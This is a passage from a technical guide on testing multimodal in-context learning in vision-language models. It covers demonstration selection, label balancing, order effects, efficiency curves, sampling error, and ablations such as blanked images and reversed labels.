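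But the pattern does not always hold. On TextVQA, IDEFICS2-8B improved from 64.6% to 69.1% with eight examples retrieved from OK-VQA, but only to 65.9% with eight retrieved from TextVQA itself. In later tests on ScienceQA and A-OKVQA, the better source of demonstrations depended on the model. A language model judged the answers in these later tests, so differences in format affected the scores less.

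A tester who wants to claim that an ability carries over to new data should therefore run the same queries with demonstrations from both sources, chosen both at random and by retrieval. A gain that appears only with retrieved examples from the same benchmark could come from matching answers.

### Demonstrations with written reasoning

A short answer such as "bike" gives the model little to learn from except the format, so Huang and colleagues added a rationale to each demonstration. They tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Llama-3.2-Vision families, and versions of those models trained to reason step by step. They also tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted either to answer directly or to reason first.

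Each reasoning model first wrote its own rationales for the demonstrations, so that they had the same form as its replies. This consistency helped LLaVA-CoT on M³CoT, a set of multi-step questions about pictures, where it scored 42.3% with eight demonstrations that contained only answers and 51.0% when they also contained rationales. But it scored higher still, 56.3%, with no demonstrations.

Most of the other results were similar. The researchers ran seven reasoning models on three benchmarks, with one, two, four and eight demonstrations, and reported each model's best few-shot score. That score beat the zero-shot score in 8 of 21 comparisons, and the largest gain was 3.3 points, by Gemini on M³CoT. The comparison favours the demonstrations, because the best of four noisy scores tends to be too high. For five of the ordinary models, the researchers also added the benchmarks' own rationales.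 The best few-shot score was below the zero-shot score in 12 of 15 cases.

Poor rationales might have explained these results, so the researchers removed the examples that the model had answered wrongly, gave it correct rationales, or did both. Most scores changed by less than two points. Removing the wrong examples raised InternVL2.5-4B-MPO's M³CoT scores by three to seven points, but they remained below its zero-shot score of 64.5%.

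Retrieval with the joint encoder usually helped the ordinary models, but it did worse than random selection for the reasoning models. Huang and colleagues suggest that similar questions can require quite different reasoning, and that random examples show the model a wider range of approaches.

They conclude that current models do not use the information in demonstrations the way in-context learning is supposed to. The evidence supports this for questions that the model can answer from the query alone, with two qualifications. Some zero-shot scores, such as InternVL2.5-8B-MPO's 98.6% on ScienceQA, left almost no room for improvement. On OK-VQA, 10 of 12 models did improve with demonstrations. Gemini's direct answers rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, and Llama-3.2-Vision rose from 20.1% to 44.0%. OK-VQA is scored by matching words, so much of this gain could again come from learning the answer format.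 The experiments did not include tasks with a hidden rule or an invented name, on which newer models do gain from demonstrations.

### Balancing the answers

If three of the four demonstrations in a yes-or-no task have the answer "yes", a model that follows the majority will answer "yes" to every query. If most of the correct answers are also "yes", the model will seem to have learned the task.

The remedy is to make each possible answer equally common in the prompt, so that a gain can't come from learning which answer is more frequent. Wang and colleagues did this whenever they could in their tests of counting and other tasks, and in their more difficult settings they also balanced ordinary pictures against altered ones. A single demonstration can't be balanced because it shows only one answer. One-shot scores are therefore the most exposed to copying, and the tester should vary which answer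 the demonstration shows.

Balancing the names in a prompt does not stop a model from copying the answer at a particular position. With two names and four demonstrations, two for each name, a model that always repeats the name in the last demonstration will score about 50%, the same as one that guesses. Testers can distinguish them by splitting the queries according to whether the last demonstration has the correct answer. A model that guesses will score about 50% on both groups, while one that always copies will score 100% on one and 0% on the other.

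### Order and irrelevant examples in SMMILE

Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SMMILE*, made this kind of comparison with medical images. Eleven doctors and medical students wrote 111 problems, each with a question about an image and at least two examples chosen to teach the task. In 69 of the problems, at least one example has the same answer as the question. The researchers changed where those examples appeared and tested nine open-weight models.

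Accuracy was up to 71 points higher when an example with the correct answer came last than when such examples came only earlier. When one came first, accuracy was lower for all nine models, by up to 47 points. The 71-point difference comes from the most extreme model and only 69 problems, but it is far outside the sampling error. It is also close to what a model that only copied answers would show. In a real clinic, nobody knows in advance which example has the right answer, so users can't exploit this effect by putting that example last.

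The effect of order is not always so strong. Zong and colleagues arranged the demonstrations they retrieved with the most similar first, with the most similar last, or in random order, and the scores usually differed by only a few points. The clearest exception was Emu2-Gen, an image-generating model. With eight demonstrations on the hidden-property task, it scored 38.5% with the most similar one last and 23.0% with it first.

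Rabow and colleagues also added one irrelevant example to each prompt, either from anywhere in the benchmark or from the same medical specialty. The average score of the nine models fell from 24.9% to 22.7% with the first kind of example and to 22.6% with the second. The researchers report these as relative drops of 9.1% and 9.5%, but the absolute drops are a little over two points, while the standard error for each model is about four. Eight of the nine models did lose accuracy with an example from anywhere in the benchmark, so the effect is probably real but small. This result does not support filtering out the occasional irrelevant example before checking for more basic problems.

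Choosing a demonstration at random and repeating its answer would score 27.9% on SMMILE. Seven of the 15 models in the main test scored below that with demonstrations. GPT-4o did best, with 49.9%, up from 32.6% without demonstrations. Any benchmark whose answers can appear in the demonstrations should report this copying baseline.

A simple way to guard against order effects is to run each set of demonstrations in several orders and average the scores. Rabow and colleagues expanded the benchmark to 1,038 problems by using up to 24 orders per problem. Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders. Four rotations require fewer runs and still put each demonstration in each position once.

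### How many demonstrations

Testers usually double the number of demonstrations at each step, from one to two, four and eight. Models with long context windows can take many more. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested closed models with up to hundreds or thousands of demonstrations and found that accuracy rose roughly log-linearly, by about the same number of points with each doubling. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) contrasts that result with tests of open-weight models, in which accuracy often levelled off and then fell.

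Rostami found much steeper losses than earlier researchers had reported. Qwen2-VL-2B sorted small photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy when given no demonstrations, but 38% when given 64 correctly labelled ones. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B fell from 72% to below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Both models kept giving valid labels, so they were choosing the wrong categories, not failing to follow the answer format. Both are very small, but Rostami also observed a decline in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model. The size of the decline varied between models, and some did not decline at all.

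Some models that coped well with many demonstrations could not learn a new rule from the prompt when Rostami tested them with invented concepts.

In some models, the cause seems to be how they combine images with text. Rostami trained a small set of additional weights in the connector (the part that passes image vectors to the language model) and in the early and middle layers. On a task with relabelled categories, this raised accuracy with 16 demonstrations from 39% to 91%. Adding the same number of weights to the late layers didn't work. Because the improvement came from training, it is better evidence of where the problem is than of what the unmodified model can do in context.

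A longer context window alone is not enough. Zong and colleagues extended the context windows of LLaVA-Next-7B and VILA-7B from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens without further training. On the invented-names task, the models' peak accuracy rose from 37.2% to 51.0% and from 38.2% to 54.0%, respectively. Both new peaks are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the extension may only have raised the models to chance. In a separate test with up to 64 demonstrations, IDEFICS-9B made better use of the larger numbers than the other models, while InternLM-XComposer2 did well with a few demonstrations but deteriorated quickly with many.

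Adding demonstrations also doesn't always add information. When Zong and colleagues gave Qwen-VL-Chat one invented name and repeated the same example several times, its score improved. Repetition did not reliably help on the other tasks, such as operator induction, where the model needs different examples to rule out the wrong operations. Testers should therefore count distinct examples separately from prompt length.

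If accuracy falls as demonstrations are added, the demonstrations may be misleading the model, or the model may be unable to handle so many pictures. To separate these causes, the tester can take questions that the model answers well without demonstrations and put the same number of unrelated pictures, with neutral captions, before each one. If accuracy still falls, the length of the prompt or the number of pictures is at least part of the problem.

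### Summarising a curve

The most informative way to report the results is a curve showing accuracy at every number of demonstrations. To compare many models, VL-ICL Bench reduces this curve to its zero-shot score, its peak and its efficiency. Efficiency is the area between the curve and a flat line at the zero-shot score, divided by the total area of the plot, which runs from 0 to 100% accuracy and from zero to the maximum number of demonstrations.

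If a(k) is the accuracy in percent with k demonstrations and K is the largest number tested, then

efficiency = (1 / 100K) ∫₀ᴷ [a(k) − a(0)] dk

The tester measures only a few points, so the area has to be estimated by interpolating between them. Joining the points with straight lines reproduces the published figures. For example, GPT-4V's scores on operator induction give 59.0%, which matches the benchmark's table.

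Here is a made-up curve, with invented numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Gain over zero-shot (points) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

The zero-shot score is 20% and the peak is 60%, at four demonstrations. The area is the sum of four strips, each as wide as the step between two measurements and as high as the average gain at its two ends:

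- from 0 to 1: 1 × 5 = 5
- from 1 to 2: 1 × 20 = 20
- from 2 to 4: 2 × 35 = 70
- from 4 to 8: 4 × 30 = 120

The total is 215 out of an available area of 8 × 100 = 800, so the efficiency is 215 / 800, or 26.9%. This means the model gained an average of 26.9 points across the range from zero to eight demonstrations.

Suppose instead that the model stayed at 20% with one, two and four demonstrations and reached 60% only with eight. The zero-shot score and the peak would be the same, but the efficiency would be 80 / 800, or 10%. Efficiency is therefore higher for models that learn from fewer examples.

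The step from four to eight demonstrations takes up half of the horizontal axis, so it influences the efficiency figure as much as all the smaller steps together. The score with four demonstrations counts three times as much as the score with one. If the tester added a measurement at 16, the step from 8 to 16 would take up half the axis instead. Two efficiency figures are comparable only if they come from the same numbers of demonstrations.

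### Sampling error, and why a peak is too high

A score on a limited number of queries only estimates the true accuracy, p. With n independent queries, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The table assumes 50% accuracy, where the standard error is largest.

| Queries | Example | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
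| 40 | Fast counting in VL-ICL Bench | 7.9 | ±15 |
| 60 | Operator induction in VL-ICL Bench | 6.5 | ±13 |
| 111 | SMMILE | 4.7 | ±9 |
| 200 | Invented names in VL-ICL Bench | 3.5 | ±7 |
| 5,000 | The largest tests of Baldassini and colleagues | 0.7 | ±1.4 |

A model that scores 50% on 60 queries might have a true accuracy of 40% or 60%. Running the same queries three times with different demonstrations, as Zong and colleagues did, reduces the error that comes from the demonstrations but not the error from having only 60 queries. Similarly, the 1,038 problems in the larger version of SMMILE are reordered versions of at most 111 originals, so the standard errors of about 1.5 points that Rabow and colleagues report are probably too small.

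Errors like these push a peak upwards, because the tester picks the highest of several scores, and that score is likely to have been raised by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with zero, one, two, four and eight demonstrations. If the five errors are independent, the highest score will be on average 1.16 standard errors above 50%, or about 57.5% with 60 queries and about 54% with 200. Using the same queries at every number of demonstrations makes the errors partly alike, which reduces the bias but seldom removes it.

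The published scores jump up and down as the number of demonstrations grows. On operator induction, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 75.6% with one demonstration, 60.6% with two, 68.9% with four and 57.8% with eight. It's hard to believe that the second demonstration made the model so much worse and the next two made it better again.

Testers can avoid the bias by fixing the number of demonstrations before the test. Or they can find the number that scores best on half of the queries and report its accuracy on the other half.

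### Reusing the same sets

For each combination of task, setting and number of demonstrations, Wang and colleagues drew ten sets of demonstrations in advance from a pool that excluded the query pictures. They tested every query with every set and reported the mean accuracy and standard deviation across the ten sets.

This design separates the effect of the examples from the difficulty of the queries. If each query had its own random demonstrations, a low score could come from difficult queries or poor examples, and the tester couldn't tell which. With shared sets, each set gets a score over the whole test, and the differences between those scores show how much the choice of examples matters. Wang and colleagues point out that their standard deviation also includes some randomness in the model's replies, since they sampled one reply for each combination of query and set. Choosing the most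 probable token at each step, as Zong and colleagues did, would remove most of that randomness.

Suppose ten sets of demonstrations give an average of 62% with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error of the average due to the choice of demonstrations is then 6 / √10, or 1.9 points. The limited number of queries adds further error. The 6-point figure is more relevant to a user who has only one set, because it is the typical difference between one set and the average.

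The tester should save the demonstration sets, including the order of the examples, and use them for every model and control. Larger sets can contain the smaller ones, so that the two-shot prompt is the one-shot prompt with one more example. A change in the score then comes from the added examples, not from a new selection.

Using the same queries throughout also allows a more sensitive comparison. Suppose demonstrations raise a model's accuracy by five points on 200 queries. If 30 answers changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the 95% range for the gain is about ±7 points, so the demonstrations may have had no effect. If 12 answers improved and 2 got worse, the gain is also five points, but the range is only about ±4.

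Retrieved sets can't be shared in this way because each query has its own. Repeating the run will give almost the same score every time, which can make the result look more certain than it is. In the MMICES experiments, the standard deviation over five runs was never more than 0.3 points. To measure how much a retrieval result depends on the available examples, the tester can randomly split the pool into several smaller pools and retrieve from each separately.

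## Removing or altering parts of the demonstrations

Even well-chosen demonstrations don't reveal which part of them the model used. A model can gain from the answers while ignoring the pictures. To check this, testers change one part of every demonstration, then run the same queries again with the same answer key. A convenient summary is the share of the gain that survives the change:

share kept = (a_altered − a₀) / (a_full − a₀)

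The share of the gain from demonstrations that remains after altering them is (a_altered − a₀) / (a_full − a₀), where a₀ is the accuracy with no demonstrations, a_full the accuracy with intact ones, and a_altered the accuracy with altered ones. A model that scores 20%, 60% and 50% respectively keeps 30 of the 40 points it gained, or 75%. If the full gain is only a point or two, the share is mostly noise and the raw scores are more informative.

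### Random and reversed labels in text

Researchers first removed or altered parts of demonstrations in text-only tests. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) tested six language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. When the researchers replaced every label with a random one from the set of possible labels, almost all models lost 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

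Random labels are sometimes correct, and with only two possible labels they are correct about half the time, so the researchers also tried making every label wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept 92% to 100% of the gain from demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models had to predict the label from the input. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing which labels were possible and what sort of text to expect.

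In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the demonstrations, for instance by marking positive reviews as negative, but scored answers to the queries against the original labels. A model that normally has accuracy a will therefore score 1 − a if it follows the reversed labels perfectly, and a score far below 50% shows that it learned the reversal. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers.

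Randomising the labels in the demonstrations removes the rule that links inputs to labels, which shows whether the model performs worse without that rule. Reversing the labels tests whether the model will follow a rule in the prompt that contradicts its training.

Instruction tuning made PaLM, a Google model, better at learning new labels but less likely to contradict familiar ones. When the labels in the demonstrations were fully reversed, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never did much worse than guessing. But when Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the untuned model of the same size by 9.6 points.

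Reversed labels usually make results worse, even when models don't reverse their answers. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports significantly worse results with reversed labels in most cases where the model did better than guessing with normal labels. How much labels matter therefore depends on the model, the task and the kind of wrong label.

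### Seven controls for demonstrations with pictures

Pictures add more parts to alter. The table lists the usual changes and how to interpret the results.

| Change | What the demonstrations lose | Result that points to use of the images | Ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the images | All visual content, and the usual layout of the prompt | The score falls about as far as it does with blank images | The score falls much further than with blank images, or doesn't fall |
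| Blank the images | Visual content | The score falls towards the zero-shot score or the guessing rate | No fall, since the query may be enough |
| Swap the images between examples | The link between each picture and its text | The score falls, although the questions and answers still fit each other | No fall, since the query may be enough |
| Shuffle the answers | The link between each answer and its picture and question | The score falls on a task with a single fixed question | The score falls on a task with varied questions, which the answers no longer fit |
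| Reverse the labels consistently | Nothing, but they now show the opposite rule | The model reverses its answers, and stops when the images are blank | The model keeps giving true answers, which it may simply prefer |
| Replace the labels with nonsense words | The ordinary meaning of the labels | The model gives new pictures the right nonsense word more often than guessing would | A score near zero under the original answer key |
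| Drop the questions | What each answer refers to | None on its own | A fall, which shows only that the questions helped |

Removing the demonstration images also changes the form of the prompt, which is probably why the base version of Idefics2 handled black images but not missing ones in captioning tests by dos Santos and colleagues. Replacing the images with black ones is therefore the cleaner control, though a caption paired with a black image is also unusual.

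Swapping images and shuffling answers produce the same mismatched pairs, perhaps in a different order, when the demonstrations have no question or all have the same one. When the questions vary, shuffling the answers may pair "What colour is the bus?" with "three", and a text-only model could notice the mismatch. Swapping the images keeps that question with its answer, "red", and changes only the picture, so it tests more directly whether the model used the pictures.

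On average, randomly shuffling the answers among the demonstrations leaves one demonstration with its original answer, however many there are. With two demonstrations, half of all shuffles change nothing. In a yes-or-no task with two demonstrations of each answer, half the demonstrations still have the correct answer on average. The tester should instead give every demonstration a different answer from its original one.

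Reversing labels is simple when there are two. For three, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a cycle in which "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction" and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". Its scores exclude replies with no recognisable label, so anyone who copies this design should also report how many replies they excluded.

Reversing the demonstration answers is most informative when the demonstration images are also blank. A model normally has to compare the answers with the images to detect the reversal. If it still reverses its own answers when the demonstration images are blank, it inferred the reversal from the text.

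If the tester gives each category its own invented word, as in the "dax" and "blicket" test, the model can learn which word goes with which category, and the answer key should use those words. If the tester puts a different random word in each demonstration and keeps the original key, the model will probably score near zero even though it can still do the task. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small text-only models demonstrations labelled with words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". The models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on the demonstrated words and less than 0.2% on the ordinary answer "dog", because they were treating the labels in the prompt as a list of permitted answers. Accuracy also fell to 12% or less when every demonstration had the same label, even a valid one, so a tester who alters the labels should avoid making them all alike.

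### Two studies of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS

*Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (WACV 2025) is the best-known study to apply these controls to images, and it also introduced the MMICES retrieval method. It tested OpenFlamingo-9B and IDEFICS-9B, two open-weight reproductions of Flamingo, with 4 to 32 randomly chosen demonstrations. The table shows the results with four demonstrations, giving VQAv2 scores as percentages and COCO scores as CIDEr values.

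| Demonstrations | OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | IDEFICS, VQAv2 | OpenFlamingo, COCO | IDEFICS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 53.6 | 54.9 | 91.2 | 97.5 |
| Images removed | 53.6 | 53.7 | 87.3 | 67.8 |
| Images blank (white) | 54.1 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 88.8 |
| A different answer to the same question | 52.5 | 54.1 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| An unrelated question | 41.5 | 47.3 | – | – |
| Random words as answers | 3.6 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
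| Intact, but no query image | 36.7 | 38.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

On VQAv2, the demonstration images made almost no difference to the scores, and neither did wrong answers of the right type, such as "five" instead of "three" for a question about the number of books in a picture. Unrelated questions lowered the scores far more, and the drop grew with the number of demonstrations, with OpenFlamingo scoring 20.0% at 32 demonstrations. Removing the query image also lowered the scores sharply, so both models did use it. They still answered more than a third of the questions correctly without it, presumably because many VQAv2 questions have an answer that is easy to guess.

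The researchers concluded that text drives in-context learning in these models and that demonstration images barely matter. The VQAv2 results support this, but the IDEFICS captioning results don't. IDEFICS lost about 30 points when the images were removed and 9 when they were blank. Part of the larger loss probably came from the change in prompt layout.

The wrong-answer condition provides even stronger evidence. All captions answer the same request, so "a different answer to the same question" presumably means the caption of another picture. With 32 demonstrations, these captions lowered IDEFICS's score from 105.6 to 53.4, but OpenFlamingo's only from 100.5 to 99.7. The wrong captions came from the same dataset and had the same style, so a model that ignored the demonstration pictures would have scored about the same. IDEFICS must therefore have been comparing the pictures with their captions.

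Baldassini and colleagues found a similar split between tasks. They gave IDEFICS-9B 16 random demonstrations, tested it on up to 5,000 items per dataset and averaged three runs. On visual question answering, removing the demonstration images or replacing them with random ones lowered the score by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Removing the questions lowered it by 3.5 points on average, and replacing them with random ones lowered it by 9.5. With many random questions, the model often answered "no", the most frequent answer in the dataset.

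Images mattered much more on tasks without questions. When classifying photographs, IDEFICS scored only 0.47 points higher with a list of category names than with no demonstrations, and random pictures also left it near its zero-shot score. In captioning, demonstrations without pictures raised the score by 31 points, and the pictures added another 20. Mismatched pictures made the model fall back on the dataset's most common phrases, and more mismatched pictures made this worse.

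These results complicate the simple definition of task recognition, under which shuffling the answers should leave the prediction unchanged. ImageNet's categories are ordinary things such as animals and household objects, so IDEFICS presumably didn't need to learn most of them from the prompt. But a photograph of a teapot labelled "zebra" both withholds the rule and suggests that the answer has nothing to do with the picture. A fall in accuracy after shuffling therefore shows that the model compared pictures with answers, but it might have done so only to recognise the familiar task of naming objects.

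The effect of removing or altering parts of the demonstrations can also depend on whether they were chosen at random or for their similarity to the query. When Baldassini and colleagues retrieved examples similar to the query, removing or randomising their images no longer made a significant difference, whereas randomising their answers lowered performance much more. The retrieved answers already resembled the correct one, so a simple vote among them did well on classification. A tester should therefore run the controls on the same kind of demonstrations as the main test.

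### A mask that hides earlier pictures

OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS inherit a design from Flamingo that makes it harder for them to use demonstration images. In their language models' self-attention layers, each text token can draw information from all the text before it. In the cross-attention layers, text tokens draw information from images, but a mask restricts each token to the image immediately before it.

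Suppose a prompt contains picture 1 with its text, picture 2 with its text, and then the query picture with its question. The information flows as follows:

1. In cross-attention, text 1 draws on picture 1, text 2 on picture 2, and the query text on the query picture alone.
2. In self-attention, the query text draws on text 1 and text 2, which already carry some information about their pictures.

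Picture 1 can therefore influence the answer only through text 1. To measure this influence, the researchers hid the demonstration pictures and compared the model's internal state just before the answer with its state for the intact prompt. The two states were about 90% similar. Hiding the query picture changed the state much more.

The mask limits the use of demonstration pictures but doesn't prevent it, since IDEFICS did use them for captions and classification. The mask also isn't necessary for the result on VQAv2. Qwen-VL, which has no such mask, scored 74.0% on VQAv2 with four intact demonstrations and 75.6% without their images. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* reports in its supplement that the scores with 16 demonstrations were 72.3% and 75.9%. Either Qwen-VL also ignored the pictures, or the pictures contained little that would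 help with VQAv2.

### Which part matters depends on the task

Xu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by testing a wider range of tasks. They used six base models with between 4 and 80 billion parameters and put four demonstrations in each prompt. They altered the demonstration images in five ways: they removed them, made them entirely black or white, added noise, replaced them with random ones, or swapped them between demonstrations. They also removed, randomised or swapped the questions and the answers separately.

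Altering the demonstration images made little difference to IDEFICS-80B's performance on medical images and on pictures in unusual styles. Altering the questions or answers did more harm on most of these tasks, and mismatched answers led to extremely poor scores on Slake-VQA, a medical benchmark. On another medical benchmark, a set of skin lesion photographs, altering the images or the text had little effect.

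The exception was key information extraction, in which a model finds a particular entry in a document, such as the total on a receipt. Removing or replacing the demonstration images lowered accuracy, sometimes to well below the zero-shot score. This makes sense because a model can learn little from an answer such as "41.20" unless it can see where on the page the answer came from.

Adding noise to the images made almost no difference even on this task. That shouldn't count as evidence that the model ignored the images, since a slightly noisy receipt is still readable. Blanking the images is a better test of whether the model uses them, because noise tests robustness.

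A change of model could explain part of the difference between the tasks. IDEFICS-80B solved at most 3 of the 200 extraction items, so Xu and colleagues ran the controls on IDEFICS2-8B instead, which solved 30. IDEFICS2-8B also lacks the mask, because it places image tokens directly in the prompt. However, the researchers saw similar patterns across tasks in their other models, including IDEFICS2-8B. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because IDEFICS2-8B started with only 30 correct answers.

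### Following reversed answers

Xu and colleagues also reversed the answers in AMBER, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows. They used 500 queries, with eight demonstrations in each prompt. None of the models reversed its answers when the demonstrations were random or had pictures similar to the query's. But when the demonstrations had questions similar to the query's, all the base models scored well below 50%, so even the small ones appeared to follow the reversed rule.

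The researchers suggest that the reversal is mainly visible in the text, so demonstrations with similar text convey it best. A simpler possibility is that the model copies answers from the demonstrations. If the query asks whether the sky is blue, and a demonstration asks the same about another picture and answers "no", the model may copy that "no". Because the demonstration's answer is reversed, the copied answer will tend to be wrong whenever the two pictures have the same true answer. The model would then score below 50% without having learned any rule. Blanking the demonstration images would help test this, because a model that only copies would keep giving the same answers.

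Wang and colleagues' objection to labelling lions as "dog" also applies. A model can answer the question about the picture as usual and then swap the two words, so the new part of the task is verbal. It still has to notice the reversal, but it may not need to read the pictures in detail to do so.

GPT-4o kept giving true answers under every selection method. Xu and colleagues speculate that it may have understood the reversal but refused to state falsehoods because of its safety training. Ordinary instruction tuning could also be responsible, since Flan-PaLM resisted reversed labels in the same way. Either way, a model that doesn't reverse its answers may still have inferred the rule. A tester can check by adding an instruction to follow the examples even when they contradict the picture. If the model then reverses its answers, it could already infer the rule from the examples.

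Another of their tests is weaker evidence of learning from demonstrations than it appears. It used 500 questions whose answers weren't in the pictures, such as the colour of writing that nobody could make out, and the desired reply was some version of "I don't know". Eight random demonstrations raised OpenFlamingo-4B's score from 12.0% to 76.2% and IDEFICS-80B's from 2.0% to 59.6%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 28.2% to 33.4%. The pool of demonstrations mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, but every query was unanswerable, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have scored 100%. Adding answerable queries would show whether the models had learned when to decline.

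### When removing the images costs nothing

The usual inference, that a model doesn't use the demonstration images if removing them doesn't lower its accuracy, is valid only if the images contained something the model needed. On VQAv2 they didn't, so removing them hardly lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy, although the model depended on the demonstration images in TrueMICL.

Shuffling the answers in the demonstrations had similarly mixed effects on Qwen3-VL. Wang and colleagues report that shuffling the labels barely affected small Qwen3-VL models, apparently the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions, on counting, colour and direction tasks. They infer that these models hardly used the content of the demonstrations. But in tests by Shabtay and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B lost nearly all its gain from demonstrations when the answers were shuffled. The difference is that a model can count an animal's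 legs from the picture alone, but can't tell from a clock face alone what to do with the numbers.

The interpretation also depends on whether the demonstrations raised the score at all. If they raise it from 20% to 60% and it stays at 60% without their images, the gain came from the text. If the score is 20% with no demonstrations, with full demonstrations, and with the images removed, the model learned nothing from the demonstrations, and the comparison can't show which part it ignored. To conclude that a model neglects images, a tester therefore needs a task that at least one other model, or a person, can solve with the demonstration images but not without them.

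### Controls on newer models

Shabtay and colleagues ran four controls on five of the TrueMICL tasks, using a generic instruction that gave no hint of the rule. One control, called a foreign rule, replaced the demonstrations with ones that follow a different rule. The table gives accuracy in percent with four demonstrations. The fine-tuned model is Qwen3-VL-8B trained on their synthetic episodes with hidden rules.

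| Demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-8B | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 66.6 | 88.6 |
| Answers shuffled | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| Images shuffled | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| Foreign rule | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| None | 32.4 | 25.7 |

Even before fine-tuning, the model relied on the pairing of pictures and answers. Demonstrations raised its score by 34.2 points, but by only 3.3 points when their answers were shuffled. The older models did the opposite on VQAv2.

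The two kinds of shuffling had almost the same effect. The researchers take this as a sign that the rule lies in the pairing of images and answers rather than in either alone. That conclusion is right, but the similar results add little support for it, because under the generic instruction each demonstration is only an image and an answer, so both shuffles produce the same kind of mismatched pairs.

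Fine-tuning clearly made the demonstrations more useful, but shuffling their answers doesn't show that the trained model relies on the pairing of inputs and answers for a larger part of its gain. The paper concludes from the larger falls after fine-tuning that the trained model depends more on its demonstrations. This is true in points, because the trained model gains 62.9 points from demonstrations and so has more to lose. But it keeps about 17% of that gain when the answers are shuffled, a slightly larger share than the original model keeps.

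Demonstrations of a foreign rule lowered scores the most. Both versions scored well below their results without demonstrations, which suggests that they applied the rule they were shown even though it was wrong for the query. Part of the drop could come from a mismatch in answer type, for instance if the replacement examples called for a colour and the query for a number. Using a foreign rule with the same answer type, such as adding the clock's numbers instead of multiplying them, would remove this possible cause.

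Researchers can also interfere with a model's use of pictures by changing its attention. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* tested this on a task where models had to name the odd one out in a picture, and only the demonstrations showed whether to go by shape or by colour. The researchers forced each model to spread its attention evenly over the image tokens, so that it could no longer focus on the relevant object. With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 69.1% to 45.4%, close to its zero-shot score of 45.2%. Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 72.9% to 50.6%, compared with 44.6% zero-shot.

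The answer could be any of 14 shapes and colours, so a model that saw nothing would have scored much lower than 45%. These two models evidently still got some information from the query picture but no longer identified which feature mattered. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the same change reduced accuracy from 78.6% to zero, far below its zero-shot score of 48.0%. A model that had only stopped learning from its demonstrations should still get some answers right, so the change probably broke Gemma's ability to answer at all.

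## Giving the same task in pictures and in words

When a model fails on a task with picture demonstrations, it may have misread the query picture, lost track among many pictures, missed the rule, or found the rule and applied it wrongly. Shuffling answers or blanking images shows which parts of the prompt the model used, but not which of these steps went wrong. A tester can narrow down the cause by giving the model the same episodes in words, as Zong and colleagues did for some VL-ICL Bench tasks. If the model also fails in words, misreading the pictures can't be the only problem.

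The usual measure is the modality gap, which is accuracy with text inputs minus accuracy with image inputs. A model that gets 80% right in words and 50% right in pictures has a gap of 30 percentage points.

The picture and text versions of a task have to contain the same information and require the same work from the model. If the task is to subtract the number of red dots from the number of blue ones, the text "five blue dots and two red dots" already gives the counts, whereas the model would have to count the items in a list such as "blue, red, blue, blue, red, blue, blue". The list is still a little easier than the picture, because the model doesn't have to find the dots.

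### Twelve shapes and 38 hidden rules

*TwinICL* (Xue and colleagues, September 2026) gives each task in both pictures and words. A program picks a row of shapes from a set of 12, such as heart, oval and pentagon, and applies a rule to the row to get the answer. It then renders the row once as a picture and once as a list of names. The text prompt and the image prompt therefore contain the same demonstrations in the same order, followed by the same query. The answers are text in both.

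The program rejects rows that would make the rule ambiguous, such as those with a tie for the most frequent shape. When scoring replies, the researchers ignore capitalisation and accept "diamond" for "rhombus", but otherwise require an exact match. A reply that lists seven shapes counts as correct only if all seven are right and in order.

They tested three Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba and three Gemma 4 models from Google, with no instruction and no reasoning before the answer. The table averages their published scores across the six models with 16 demonstrations.

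| Family | Tasks | Example rule | Text (%) | Images (%) | Range of gaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 7 | Return the second of five shapes | 75.6 | 43.9 | 17.5 to 49.4 |
| Relation | 10 | Say "foo" if the first and last shapes match, otherwise "bar" | 63.1 | 61.0 | −0.8 to 4.3 |
| Aggregation | 2 | Count the distinct shapes | 82.8 | 66.8 | 1.6 to 26.4 |
| Transformation | 19 | Write the row in reverse | 36.8 | 12.1 | 13.2 to 41.4 |

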